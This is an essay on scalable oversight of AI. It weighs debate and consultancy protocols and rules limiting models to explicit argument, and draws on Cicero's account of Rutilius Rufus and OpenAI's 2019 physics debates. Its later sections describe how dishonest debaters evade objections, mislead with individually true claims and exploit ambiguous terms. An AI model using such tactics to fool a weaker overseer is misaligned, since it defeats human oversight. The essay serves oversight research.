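# Restricting AI systems to explicit argument: what it protects against and what overseers fail to understand

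## What is restricted, and the two errors an overseer can make

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more, or can work out more, than whoever judges their output. The overseer may be a person or a weaker AI model, and must decide whether to accept claims it could not have reached alone. One family of proposals restricts the capable system to explicit argument, meaning that it may give only a conclusion, the premises under it and the steps between them, laid out so that the overseer can examine each one separately. This restriction should make false claims harder to pass off, but it may also make surprising true claims harder to understand or believe. It is worth having only if stopping those false claims matters more than losing some true ones.

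*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) orders tasks by how hard they are for people to oversee. People can demonstrate some tasks to a machine. There are others they cannot perform but can recognise when done well, such as a robot's backflip. On harder tasks, a person may read an answer and its explanation and still be unable to tell whether the answer is right, because any flaw is too subtle to notice. The paper's example is the board game Go, in which a weaker player shown a single move by AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any amateur, cannot judge how good the move is.

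A wrong verdict does more damage in training than in a single decision. Developers commonly tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate outputs, a second model learns from the ratings to predict what people will approve of, and its predictions become the reward. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training teaches models merely to sound truthful. The rater need not be human. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether a weak judge gives a stronger model better reward labels after a debate than after a consultancy or after seeing only the answer.

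### Debate and consultancy

In consultancy, the simpler arrangement, one adviser argues for an answer before a judge who knows less and can ask questions. The experimenter decides beforehand which answer the adviser must defend. In the version Michael and colleagues used, the adviser defends the wrong answer half the time. They meant this to represent a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback.

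In debate, a second, equally capable system argues the other side. Under the rules of Irving and colleagues, both agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human then picks one winner, so the other agent loses, perhaps on the instruction that "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." In their holiday example, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge, who may not have thought of passports, now has one small fact to weigh. Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that only experiment can show whether this holds in a given setting. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through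 Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that human judges grew more accurate after debates but not after consultancies.

Neither word specifies how the participants may speak. A debater can write free prose or keep to explicit argument, and a protocol can mix the two. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, debaters argued about a story in their own words, but the interface highlighted every verbatim quotation from it, so a judge who could not read the story could at least rely on those passages. A highlighted quotation is a checkable claim, meaning one that the overseer can test with the means available.

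### Four things a rule can take out

A rule requiring plain speech can remove false statements, claims the overseer cannot check, rhetorical devices, or aids to understanding, and these removals have very different effects. A rhetorical device is a feature of wording, order, tone or story that influences a judgement without being a reason for it. An aid to understanding is an example, analogy, picture or rewording that helps someone grasp a reason already given.

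Take an invented case. A depot manager must renew a contract with one of two delivery firms and has last year's log to hand. Northway was late with 136 of its 1,000 deliveries, Calder with 88 of its 1,000. An AI adviser writes:

> Renew with Northway. It has never lost a parcel, and its drivers care more. Don't be the manager who dumped a loyal partner over one misleading number. On city routes, Northway was late with 8 of 200 deliveries and Calder with 48 of 800. On mountain routes, Northway was late with 128 of 800 and Calder with 40 of 200. A surgeon who takes the hardest cases can lose more patients than a colleague and still be the better surgeon.

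The log lists three lost parcels. A rule against false statements therefore gives:

> Renew with Northway. Its drivers care more. Don't be the manager who dumped a loyal partner over one misleading number. On city routes, Northway was late with 8 of 200 deliveries and Calder with 48 of 800. On mountain routes, Northway was late with 128 of 800 and Calder with 40 of 200. A surgeon who takes the hardest cases can lose more patients than a colleague and still be the better surgeon.

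No true claim suffers. But somebody had to know that the boast about parcels was false, and here the log settled it. Where the overseer has nothing like the log, a ban on falsehood has no way to operate, and in practice a rule-maker who wants one has to ask for checkable claims instead:

> Renew with Northway. Don't be the manager who dumped a loyal partner over one misleading number. On city routes, Northway was late with 8 of 200 deliveries and Calder with 48 of 800. On mountain routes, Northway was late with 128 of 800 and Calder with 40 of 200. A surgeon who takes the hardest cases can lose more patients than a colleague and still be the better surgeon.

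The remark about the drivers may well have been true. The manager could not test it, so it went, as an experienced adviser's well-founded hunch would also go. Next the rule removes rhetorical devices:

> I recommend renewing with Northway. On city routes, Northway was late with 8 of 200 deliveries and Calder with 48 of 800. On mountain routes, Northway was late with 128 of 800 and Calder with 40 of 200. A surgeon who takes the hardest cases can lose more patients than a colleague and still be the better surgeon.

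The sentence about the loyal partner would have worked just as well for Calder, which is a fair test of a rhetorical device. It did do one honest job, though: it warned the manager that the total was misleading. Real sentences often do both, and a rule that deletes the sentence loses the warning along with the pressure. Last, the rule removes aids to understanding:

> Renew with Northway. On city routes, Northway was late with 8 of 200 deliveries and Calder with 48 of 800. On mountain routes, Northway was late with 128 of 800 and Calder with 40 of 200.

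This is still a good argument, and every figure in it is in the log. Northway was late 4% of the time in the city against Calder's 6%, and 16% of the time in the mountains against 20%. Its total is worse only because it makes four times as many mountain deliveries as Calder. A firm can be better on both kinds of road and worse overall, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. But this seems impossible, so a manager who remembers 136 against 88 may well decide that the adviser made a mistake. The surgeon example added no evidence about deliveries, but it made the evidence believable. A restriction's comprehension cost is the true conclusions that an overseer rejects or misunderstands because the restriction took away what would have made them clear.

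The surgeon comparison can also mislead. It would sound just as convincing attached to a log in which Northway was slower on both kinds of road. American trial law has rules for this problem. Under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence (U.S. House of Representatives print, as amended to December 2024), a court may exclude relevant evidence if a danger such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. Rule 107, new in that edition, covers "illustrative aids" separately. A court may let a party use an aid to help jurors understand, unless the same sort of danger substantially outweighs the help. The aid is not evidence and normally stays out of the jury room. The committee note in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, whose examples include diagrams, charts and computer simulations, accepts that such aids can be "critically important"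 to understanding, but warns that they may distort or oversimplify the evidence or create prejudice. Both tests favour allowing material, and both depend on a judge who can compare the aid with the evidence behind it. An overseer facing a more capable system may have nobody able to make that comparison, which makes a blanket ban on aids tempting.

### Soundness and completeness

Accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one are separate errors, and computer scientists who study proofs have a name for the absence of each. A procedure is sound if the overseer rejects false claims however cleverly someone argues them. It is complete if the overseer accepts true claims, honestly argued. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, write this down for a "prover" that solves problems and a "verifier" that checks the solutions. Let c(x, z)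 be 1 when z is a correct solution to problem x and 0 otherwise, and let v(x, z) be 1 when the verifier accepts it and 0 when it does not. Then:

- completeness: for every problem x, the helpful prover's solution h(x) has c(x, h(x)) = v(x, h(x)) = 1;
- soundness: for every problem x and every prover s of the same model family, if c(x, s(x)) = 0 then v(x, s(x)) = 0.

Completeness has to hold for only one cooperative prover, while soundness has to hold against every prover in the family, including one that tries to cheat. No person or neural network meets either standard perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues settle for a helpful prover that is usually right and a verifier that accepts most of that prover's correct solutions and rarely accepts an incorrect solution under a limited amount of attack.

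An overseer who rejects everything is perfectly sound but never accepts a true claim. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) covers a less trivial version of this trade-off, in which a person must decide whether to accept an argument from a language model that the person could not have produced. The person runs a series of checks and rejects the argument if any check fails. More checks make a false claim less likely to get through, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail, because the model may answer badly or the person may slip. The proven lower bound on the probability of accepting a true claim is found by multiplying together, for every round, the chance that neither happens. If that chance were 95% in every round (an invented figure), the lower bound would be about 77% for five rounds and 60% for ten.

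### Why argument should favour whoever is right

The best-known short case for preferring argument is *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), an essay on political persuasion by Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist behind the blog Slate Star Codex. The writer Tim Harford had suggested that compelling stories and documentaries might help convey facts to people whom facts alone do not reach, and his main example of the problem was the tobacco industry's campaign of doubt. Alexander replied that tobacco companies can make documentaries too. He called narrative, rhetoric and violence symmetric weapons because they work equally well for whoever uses them, so a side that wins with them wins by luck. He argued that logical debate is an asymmetric weapon, stronger in the hands of the people who are right, since "when done right, it can only prove things that are true."

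Applied to oversight, the argument is that a rule that removes symmetric material, which helps true and false claims alike, leaves the part that separates them. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental support for the premise about symmetry. In its study of 369 human judges, changes such as extra length, jargon and fallacious reasoning moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them, right or wrong.

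Alexander said the advantage appears only when everyone is "charitable and intelligent and wise", and he doubted whether such conditions ever occur. He also conceded that logical debate is slow and works only on people who argue in good faith and are smart enough to follow the issues. That last requirement is a problem for oversight, which is hard because the overseer may be unable to follow the issues.

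His *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), published on the same blog two years later, considers questions where the easy arguments mostly support the wrong answer and the hard ones the right answer, so a sincere student gets further from the truth for a while by studying. Limiting the length of arguments can do similar harm. Alexander thinks that higher pay for members of Congress would repay its small cost many times over, but explaining why takes a paragraph and the objection about starving single mothers takes a line, so the objection wins on Twitter. LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* includes Davis Kingsley's more general warning that a method can also be asymmetric in favour of the wrong side. The depot is an example. "Northway was late 136 times and Calder 88" is short, true and checkable, but it supports the wrong firm, so restricting everyone to bare claims would help Calder.

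### When the exchange pays

Whether a restriction is worth the loss in the overseer's understanding depends on how often the system is right. Suppose an overseer performs as follows (all figures are invented).

| | Free prose | Explicit argument only |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 80% | 55% |
| False claims accepted | 40% | 10% |

The restriction loses 25 points on true claims and gains 30 on false ones. Let p be the share of claims that are true. The share of correct verdicts is then

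- free prose: 0.80p + 0.60(1 − p)
- explicit argument only: 0.55p + 0.90(1 − p)

If p is the share of the system's claims that are true, the overseer makes fewer mistakes with the restriction when 0.30(1 − p) > 0.25p, or when p is below 0.30 / 0.55, about 55%. Above that threshold, the overseer makes fewer mistakes with free prose.

Counting mistakes treats both errors as equally bad, which they may not be. If accepting a falsehood does five times the harm of rejecting a truth, the condition becomes 5 × 0.30(1 − p) > 0.25p, so 1.50 > 1.75p, and the restriction wins up to about 86%. For 1,000 claims:

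| Share of claims that are true | Mistakes, free prose | Mistakes, restricted | Harm at five to one, free prose | Harm at five to one, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 275 | 1,100 | 475 |
| 80% | 240 | 380 | 560 | 460 |
| 90% | 220 | 415 | 380 | 455 |

Consultancy experiments usually match the table's 50% row, where the adviser is right half the time. Michael and colleagues chose that rate to make consultancy comparable with debate, and they note that a model trained on human feedback may be right more often. An experiment at 50% can measure both acceptance rates, but its overall accuracy figure will make a restriction look better than it would be for a system that is right 90% of the time. At 80%, the restricted overseer in the table rejects 540 of 1,000 claims, including 360 true ones.

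When a model is trained with acceptance as the reward, its incentive to be truthful depends on how much more often true claims are accepted than false ones. That difference is 40 points in free prose (80 minus 40) and 45 under the restriction (55 minus 10), so on these numbers the restriction barely improves the average incentive. The average also doesn't show which true claims are accepted. If the overseer mostly rejects the surprising ones, training on those verdicts gives the model an incentive to stop making them.

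## The trial of Rutilius Rufus and the ancient argument for plain speech

The complaint that an honest speaker can lose a case by arguing plainly is more than two thousand years old, and its standard example is the trial of Publius Rutilius Rufus, a former Roman consul. Some time between 94 and 92 BC, a jury convicted him of extorting money from the province of Asia, and he went into exile. Rutilius had served there as deputy to the governor, Quintus Mucius Scaevola, and the two men had punished abuses by the private contractors who collected Rome's taxes in the province. Nearly every ancient writer about the trial treats the prosecution as the tax collectors' revenge.

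The best-known account is in Book 1 of Cicero's *De Oratore*, a dialogue on public speaking finished in 55 BC. The speaker is Marcus Antonius, a leading advocate of Rutilius's time and the grandfather of Mark Antony. Antonius says that Rutilius would not beg the judges for mercy, or let anyone plead his case with more ornament than the plain truth allowed. Rutilius gave a small part to his eloquent young nephew, Gaius Cotta, and Scaevola spoke simply and clearly. Nobody groaned or appealed for pity. Rutilius followed the Stoics, who held that honourable conduct is the only good and that a wise person does not feel pity, and Antonius jokes that nobody even stamped a foot for fear of seeming to renounce them. He says the hearing might have taken place in Plato's imaginary republic. He tells Lucius Crassus, the other great advocate of the day, that a speech in Crassus's usual manner would have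 overcome the accusers' cruelty.

Antonius contrasts this with Servius Galba, whose methods Rutilius despised. Galba faced ruin in 149 BC for massacring Lusitanians who had surrendered to him in Spain. Before the Roman people, he lifted the orphaned son of a famous relative almost onto his shoulders and commended his own two small sons to their care, like a soldier making his will before battle. He got off, and his enemy Cato the Elder recorded that he would have been punished without the children and the tears. Such appeals are a good example of what Alexander called a symmetric weapon, because they saved a man who was probably guilty and, on Antonius's account, would also have saved Rutilius, who was innocent. Banning them would have prevented Galba's escape but would not have helped Rutilius.

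### What the evidence supports

Cicero, in *Brutus, a History of Famous Orators*, writes in his own voice that Rutilius was "perfectly innocent" and that he turned down both Crassus and Antonius in order to plead for himself. In *De Oratore*, Cicero has one of the rejected advocates explain to the other why Rutilius lost. The conviction and the refusal of both advocates seem well established. Rutilius was probably innocent, but the evidence comes from friendly sources. Cicero visited him in exile, and *A Dictionary of Greek and Roman biography and mythology* lists an autobiography in at least five books, so the tradition may owe a good deal to Rutilius's own account. In his favour, the people he had supposedly robbed hosted him as an honoured guest during his exile. Graver (2017), in *The Dregs of Romulus*, a study of how Cicero portrayed the Stoics, warns that the real case may have been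 quite different from what Cicero believed.

The claim that the plain defence caused the conviction is much weaker. The jurors all came from the equestrian order, the wealthy class to which the tax-collectors belonged, and they may have wanted to be rid of him whatever anyone said. His speech is lost, so nobody can check how plain it was. *Brutus* also describes Cotta's short speech as being in "the true style of an orator", which is hard to reconcile with Antonius's account of a courtroom where nobody raised their voice. Antonius is also insincere within the dialogue. As Graver explains, he argues in this part of Book 1 that orators have no need of philosophy, a position he does not hold, and Crassus says afterwards that he suspects as much.

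Antonius also likens Rutilius to Socrates. This is a worse example, because Socrates angered his judges by being defiant, and a speaker can avoid ornament and still be polite. Socrates admired a speech that the orator Lysias had written for his trial but declined to use it, comparing it to a pair of comfortable but effeminate shoes. After the guilty verdict, the judges asked him what penalty he deserved, and he proposed free meals for life at public expense. They were so angry that they condemned him to death.

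Cicero himself, though, held for years that Stoic speech fails before ordinary people. He says in *Brutus* that the Stoic manner of arguing is too precise to hold the attention of common people, and that Scaevola's defence of his friend Rutilius, though accurate and elegant, lacked the force and fullness that such a trial required. In Book 3 of *De Oratore*, in a passage that Graver translates, Crassus calls Stoic speech bare, alien to the ears of the common people, and obscure. These complaints mix two failures, since a juror may follow an argument and remain unmoved, or may not follow it at all. Only the second is a comprehension cost in the sense used earlier, and Cicero never says how much it contributed to Rutilius's defeat.

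*Brutus* also contains evidence that the audience matters as much as the style. Marcus Scaurus, a rival of Rutilius, spoke so gravely that he seemed to be testifying rather than pleading a case. Cicero thought this style was poorly suited to the courts but excellent for calm debate in the Senate. Rutilius himself had been acquitted in an earlier trial for electoral bribery. The younger Cato, as strict a Stoic as any, was a superb speaker because he studied with teachers of rhetoric as well as learning to reason from the Stoics.

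### The argument for austerity

A reason for speaking as Rutilius did has to be more than a taste for hardship. Dow (2023), in *Aesthetic Austerity in Persuasion*, reconstructs one that the Stoics and other ancient thinkers put forward. In slightly simplified wording it runs:

1. Other things being equal, people should avoid a method of persuasion in so far as its success depends on the audience's judgement being open to influence from anything except good reasons and evidence.
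2. The aesthetic features of a speech, such as fine words and pleasing rhythms, are not themselves good reasons or evidence.
3. So, other things being equal, people should avoid methods whose success depends on those features influencing the audience's judgement.

The first premise derives the duties of a speaker from the duties of a listener. Jurors ought to believe what the evidence supports, so an advocate who gets them to count a good cadence in the defendant's favour has led them into a mistake, even if the verdict is right and even if he did not realise the cadence was influencing them. The second premise is hard to deny for ordinary questions, since nobody thinks a defendant is more likely to be innocent because his lawyer's sentences have a good rhythm. It does have odd exceptions, such as a speaker trying to prove that he is a gifted speaker.

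The phrase "other things being equal" allows exceptions for emergencies. Dow accepts that it may be morally right to sway people by other means when lives are at stake or to prevent an atrocity. This exception makes the rule hard to apply to trials, because an innocent man facing ruin seems to be in an emergency, and any defendant can claim to be innocent.

Rutilius refused to use displays of grief and appeals for pity as well as fine wording. The first premise can cover these too, though Dow says little about emotion beyond remarking that the emotions a speaker arouses should be justified. Pity for an innocent man about to lose everything is surely justified, but the jurors could not tell whether their pity was justified without first knowing that he was innocent, which was the question they had to decide.

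### Two challenges

The first challenge is that some famous speeches seem to break the rule without doing anything wrong. In October 2020 Barack Obama, campaigning for Joe Biden, listed government departments that he said the Trump administration had handed to corporate interests. He introduced three with the same phrase, then added two more in looser wording, as though further examples kept occurring to him. The repetition made the list memorable, and the change in wording made the supply of examples seem endless. In April 1968 Martin Luther King told an audience worried about the future of the civil rights struggle that he had been to the mountaintop and seen the promised land, casting himself as Moses. Abraham Lincoln's Gettysburg Address moves from the nation's past to its future and from birth through death to "a new birth of freedom", which makes a Union victory feel like the story's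 necessary ending. Flatter speeches with the same information would have persuaded fewer people, but Dow says most of us see nothing improper in these three and much to admire.

The second challenge is that austere speech usually loses. It starts from the observation that real courts and assemblies, for all their faults, often improve collective judgement by getting people to weigh reasons, and that successful speeches help them do it. To that extent, the speakers must be succeeding by methods they ought to use. But if methods that keep style from influencing the audience's evaluation tend to fail in these places, then the methods that succeed there must let style influence it. So speakers ought to use some methods that the austerity argument forbids, and the argument's conclusion is false.

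Whether plain speech tends to lose is an empirical question, and Dow leaves its full evaluation to others. He finds the claim plausible because politicians employ speechwriters, because organisational leaders talk to him about needing the "dark arts" of persuasion, and because the world spent an estimated $780 billion or more on advertising in 2021. This is evidence that people believe style works, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if nobody could use it, since two rival firms may each advertise heavily only because the other does.

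Dow gives two reasons why an austere speaker might fail. Plain speech may make too little impression on its own, or a less scrupulous opponent may defeat it. Rutilius risked both, because he kept to plain speech when his accusers didn't have to. A rule that binds both sides removes the second risk, and Aristotle knew of courts that had one. In *Rhetoric* 1.1 he complains that handbook writers on speaking concentrate on arousing prejudice, pity and anger, which have nothing to do with the facts of the case. He compares working on a juror's emotions to bending a ruler before measuring with it. If every city had the rules that well-governed cities have, he says, these writers would have nothing left to teach. His example is the Areopagus, an Athenian court that tried homicides and forbade litigants to speak off the subject.

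The Areopagus rule would have stopped Galba. It would probably have allowed Obama's list, since a well-phrased statement about the subject is still about the subject. It also would not have helped a juror who could not follow a bare argument. Aristotle discusses wording separately, in *Rhetoric* 3.1. He says that in justice speakers should fight with the facts alone, and that everything beyond proof is superfluous. But he accepts that they have to study style, because the defects of their hearers give it great power. More importantly, he concedes that style has a modest but necessary place in all teaching, because how one puts a thing makes some difference to how clear it is, though he adds that nobody uses fine language to teach geometry.

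The second challenge has another weakness, however often plain speech loses. It assumes that when a court reaches a good judgement through persuasive speeches, the speakers' methods must have been proper. But two showy advocates of about equal skill may cancel each other out and leave the jurors roughly where the evidence would have put them. The court would then deserve the credit for the result, not the advocates' methods. Austerity could therefore be the right rule for speakers even though the court works tolerably well without it.

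### Three ways to answer

Dow considers three responses. Someone could keep the rule and stay out of public persuasion, on the grounds that admired speeches are manipulative and that assemblies so easily swayed by style are less valuable than they look. Or someone could keep the rule, speak in public anyway, and accept frequent defeat, trusting that very clear evidence will sometimes be enough. Cicero thought that several Stoics did this, and Rutilius is an obvious candidate. Both positions are consistent, but Dow objects that they require us to say that Obama, King and Lincoln used illicit means, and that institutions which seem to work well are largely closed to legitimate persuasion.

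The first of those drawbacks may be smaller than it looks. In setting out the case for withdrawal, Dow says that we may overlook manipulation in speeches for causes we support. His three admired speakers supported causes that most readers of a philosophy journal probably favour. To test the intuition properly, we would need to see whether beauty still looked innocent in an equally beautiful speech for a bad cause.

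Dow prefers to keep the argument and read its conclusion more narrowly. Under its premises, style may not influence how an audience evaluates a view or which verdict it reaches, but it may hold people's attention, direct it to an important reason, or help them understand and remember that reason. The reason itself must then be what persuades them. This is close to Aristotle's remark about teaching, and it would let a speaker use what the previous section called aids to understanding, but not rhetorical devices.

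The distinction works well for Obama's speech. The repetition draws attention to how many examples there are, and if there really are many, their number is a good reason for the conclusion. If he had listed the only five that exist, the same phrasing would mislead. Lincoln's structure likewise directs attention to his argument that the living owe it to the dead to finish their work. Dow sets aside whether that argument is good.

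King is a harder case. He offers no argument in the closing passage, so Dow says that the audience is relying on his testimony as a credible authority on the movement's prospects, and that the imagery draws attention to his credibility. But elsewhere Dow says that the rule forbids a patrician voice, national flags or expensive tailoring when these make a speaker seem more credible than his reasons warrant. A man who says he has looked over into the promised land surely gains some authority from the picture. The image may only have reminded people of authority King had earned over years of work, but a listener would already have to know his record to tell whether it did that or inflated his authority.

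Dow gives Boris Johnson's 2019 party conference speech as an example of forbidden rhetoric. Parliament could not agree on how to leave the European Union, and Johnson compared it to a frozen laptop, a school that inspectors would close and a reality show whose contestants deserved to be voted off. According to Dow, the jokes distracted people from the important fact that Parliament was divided because the country was. A defender might answer that the jokes focused attention on Johnson's point that the deadlock was absurd. Dow replies that Johnson merely asserted the absurdity, and that people have to accept it for a moment to get the joke, which makes it more believable than it should be. This is a good reply, but King also asserted things without argument, so much depends on whether there is a real reason to believe the assertion.

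Cicero, who deplored what plain speech did to Rutilius, had himself used the same lively technique successfully. In 63 BC he defended Lucius Murena, a newly elected consul who, in Graver's judgement, had evidently broken the election law. The prosecutor was the younger Cato. Cicero said as little as he could about the charges, stressed how badly Rome needed an experienced soldier, and made fun of the Stoic doctrine that all misdeeds are equal, so that needlessly killing a chicken is as bad as strangling one's father. Later writers report that the jury roared with laughter, and it acquitted Murena.

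### Could anyone tell the two effects apart?

Dow suggests asking listeners why a speech persuaded them. A listener persuaded by Obama's speech would probably mention example after example of departments serving corporate interests, and would say nothing about rhythm. Dow stipulates that she is not deceived about her own psychology, and the argument depends mostly on that stipulation. People seldom say they believed something because it was nicely put. They would give the reason that was nicely put, whether the phrasing had helped them understand it or had made it seem stronger than it was.

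A deeper difficulty is that the attention jurors give a reason affects how much it counts in their decision. Suppose there are five good reasons to acquit a man and five equally good reasons to convict him, and his advocate makes the reasons to acquit so memorable that the jurors forget the others. They may have understood every reason correctly and given each one they remember its proper weight, but they will still acquit. Dow acknowledges that a speaker may focus attention disproportionately, and says that a full account of how speakers should direct it is a further task. Until someone supplies that account, the narrower rule permits much of what the original argument was meant to stop.

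An outsider could learn more by applying the same style to good and bad arguments than by asking the listener. Suppose jurors hear sound and unsound arguments, first in plain language and then in ornate language, with one of two possible results (the figures are invented).

| | Sound arguments accepted | Unsound arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 50% | 30% |
| Styled, where style helps jurors grasp the reasons | 70% | 20% |
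| Styled, where style sways the verdict | 70% | 50% |

For sound arguments, the gain is 20 points either way. The difference appears with unsound arguments, since a juror who understands a bad argument better should find it easier to reject. But this difference is visible only across many cases, and no single juror or advocate could detect it from one speech.

Even this test works only if understanding an argument lets the hearer see what is wrong with it. Plato's *Gorgias* (456) describes a case where it might not. Gorgias, a teacher of rhetoric, claims that he often visited the sick with his brother, a doctor. When the doctor could not persuade a patient to take medicine or undergo surgery, Gorgias did so by rhetoric alone. The story makes a strong case for eloquence, because the doctor's advice was true and he had failed to get it accepted by speaking plainly. But Gorgias then boasts that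 if an orator and a doctor competed before an assembly for a post as public physician, the orator would get the job. Socrates soon makes him admit that the orator is more persuasive than the doctor only among people who know nothing of medicine.

Plato does not report what Gorgias told the patients. Gorgias may have vividly described what would happen if they went untreated, which would have helped them grasp a reason the doctor had explained badly. Or he may just have had a reassuring manner. A patient who knew no medicine would have taken the drug in either case, and would have found an equally vivid description of a worthless drug just as easy to understand.

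## Physics debates conducted in short claims

In the second half of 2019, researchers at OpenAI put judges in much the same position as Gorgias's patients, but with physics instead of medicine. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare training an AI system on human ratings to paying a physicist based on how good their answers look to a layperson. They looked for debate rules under which the expert would do better by being right.

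People who understood the physics played the two debaters, standing in for very capable AI systems. One honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. A judge who knew less physics had to pick between them. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need a firm grasp of concepts but little calculation. The team had also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read in full, but chose physics partly because its concepts are unfamiliar and confusing to the judge. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

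The team had started with a more conventional experiment. Debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and online workers judged the transcripts. The team planned to compare the workers' accuracy with that of judges who had seen nothing and judges who had seen a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer, which is close to consultancy. The workers rushed, but verdicts were still unreliable when the team switched to very smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The researchers decided that the rules had to change, and from then on they mostly tested new rules among themselves, fixing each failure as they found it.

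*Writeup* therefore reports what experienced researchers noticed, not the results of a controlled comparison. It gives no accuracy figures for free text or for the stricter rules that followed, so readers cannot work out how many false answers the rules stopped or how many true ones were lost because of them. Its value is in its detailed descriptions of the failures.

### How free text failed

An honest debater should be able to find the weak step in a bad argument and focus the debate on it. In free-text debates, the dishonest debater kept evading this. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the iceberg's density varied from one part to another. The dishonest debater avoided answering by asking what "varying" meant and adding a new question. Judges lost track of which questions the debaters had answered. The dishonest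 debater often took control of the discussion and steered it away from the weak parts of their case, and many debates turned into two people repeating their most compelling point in slightly different words.

Rutilius could have used all of these tactics without breaking his own rule, because none of them needs fine language or an appeal to pity. The Areopagus's ban on speaking off the subject would have stopped some of them, but a debater who pretends not to understand a question is still speaking about the subject. The team therefore structured the debate so that a debater could not ignore an objection.

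### The rules

By the end of 2019 a debate ran as follows.

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. It consists of a main claim and two to four supporting claims, and the whole thing may not exceed 250 characters, or roughly forty words.
2. Both then write objections, again in at most 250 characters. An objection can attack a particular claim or the way the argument fits together.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to their argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument. By challenging one, a debater accepts that the whole debate may depend on it.
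4. One challenged objection becomes the topic of a new round, in which one side defends the original claim and the other defends the objection. The team had no settled method for choosing the objection, so it let the dishonest side choose, as a cautious assumption.
5. The rounds continue until no challenged objection remains or the debate reaches a fixed limit. The judge then decides whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it. Earlier rounds serve mainly as context, but whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

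The judge is also told that exactly one debater is trying to be helpful and make only true claims. This makes judging easier, because the judge can accept anything both sides agree on and can decide against a debater on clear evidence of a single lie. Barnes and colleagues worried that it might work less well for training, since a debater who lies a little may get no more reward than one who lies a lot, in which case an AI system could not learn honesty gradually.

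These rules restrict length and layout. They allow analogies, examples and loaded words, but these all count toward the debater's 250 characters.

### One round on the ice cube

In one of the team's questions, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floats in water. When the cube melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise?

The water level stays the same, if we ignore the tiny weight of the air in the bubble. Suppose the cube contains 90 grams of ice. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, so the cube pushes aside 90 grams, or 90 cubic centimetres. When the ice melts, it becomes 90 grams of water, which takes up exactly that space. The bubble only makes the cube float higher.

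Here is how the first round might go. The wording is invented, and both sides keep within the limits.

| | Honest side | Dishonest side |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The level stays the same. | The level goes down. |
| Supporting claim 1 | A floating object displaces its own weight of water. | Part of the bubble is under water. |
| Supporting claim 2 | The air in the bubble weighs almost nothing. | When the ice melts, the air escapes. |
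| Supporting claim 3 | The ice melts into water of the same weight, which exactly fills the space it displaced. | Water then flows into the space the air took up. |
| Objection to the other side | This ignores the ice above the surface. It melts too, and makes up for the lost air. | That space included the bubble, and air does not turn into water. |

Suppose the honest side challenges the objection about air, and the dishonest side picks that objection for the next round. The debate is now only about whether the melted ice fills the whole space, bubble included. The honest side might write, "With or without a bubble, 90 g of floating ice pushes aside 90 g of water. When the ice melts, it becomes 90 g of water." A judge who accepts that floating objects displace their own weight in water should agree.

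A judge who has never met that principle has little basis for accepting the honest answer, and air plainly does not turn into water. A picture might help: "Lift the ice out and imagine the hole staying open. It would hold 90 g of water." But that takes 80 characters, and the honest argument in the first round already uses about 210, so the honest side would have to remove one of its reasons to fit the picture in. A limit on length can therefore make an argument harder to understand even when the rules allow explanatory aids.

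The supporting claims in the dishonest column are also all true. Part of the bubble is under water, the air does escape, and water does flow into the space. But the argument leaves out the extra ice that the bubble was holding above the surface, which melts as well. In their early debates, Barnes and colleagues often saw dishonest arguments like this, which broke the problem down in the wrong way and used individually true claims to reach the wrong answer. The honest side did worse when it spent the debate attacking such a breakdown than when it presented its own case, so the rules require both debaters to write an argument at the same time.

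Splitting an argument into claims can make this trick harder to answer, because if the next round has to be about one of the supporting claims, the honest debater must attack something true. The 2019 rules addressed this by allowing objections to the structure of an argument. *Debate update*, a December 2020 follow-up by Barnes and Christiano, describes a more explicit remedy, which adds a question to every round about which answer the claims in that round actually support. The honest debater can focus the debate on that question and explain what the breakdown leaves out. But the judge must then assess how several claims fit together, which is harder than checking one of them. Other researchers have since measured how far a speaker can mislead people with true statements alone.

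### What 250 characters could not pin down

Short claims also left room for ambiguity. In debates about an iceberg with an air bubble, "the iceberg" could mean the ice together with the air inside it, or only the ice. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water does not spill because the air under the surface no longer displaces any water. If it means the ice and air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but there is no increase.

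The dishonest debater could therefore defend each step with whichever meaning made it true. The honest debater had 250 characters to explain both meanings and show where the argument switched between them to someone who had only just learned what displacement was. Barnes and colleagues say this did not work reliably, and they expected the problem to get much worse with harder subjects, since displacement is a fairly simple idea.

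The team rejected the obvious rule that anyone who argues ambiguously loses, because honest debaters will inevitably be ambiguous too. Precise definitions take space, and a small claim taken out of an argument loses the context that made its meaning clear. The rule would have led judges to reject many true answers, though without it they would go on accepting false ones. The length limit was meant to protect the judge's time and attention, but it also made it easier for dishonest debaters to avoid being caught.

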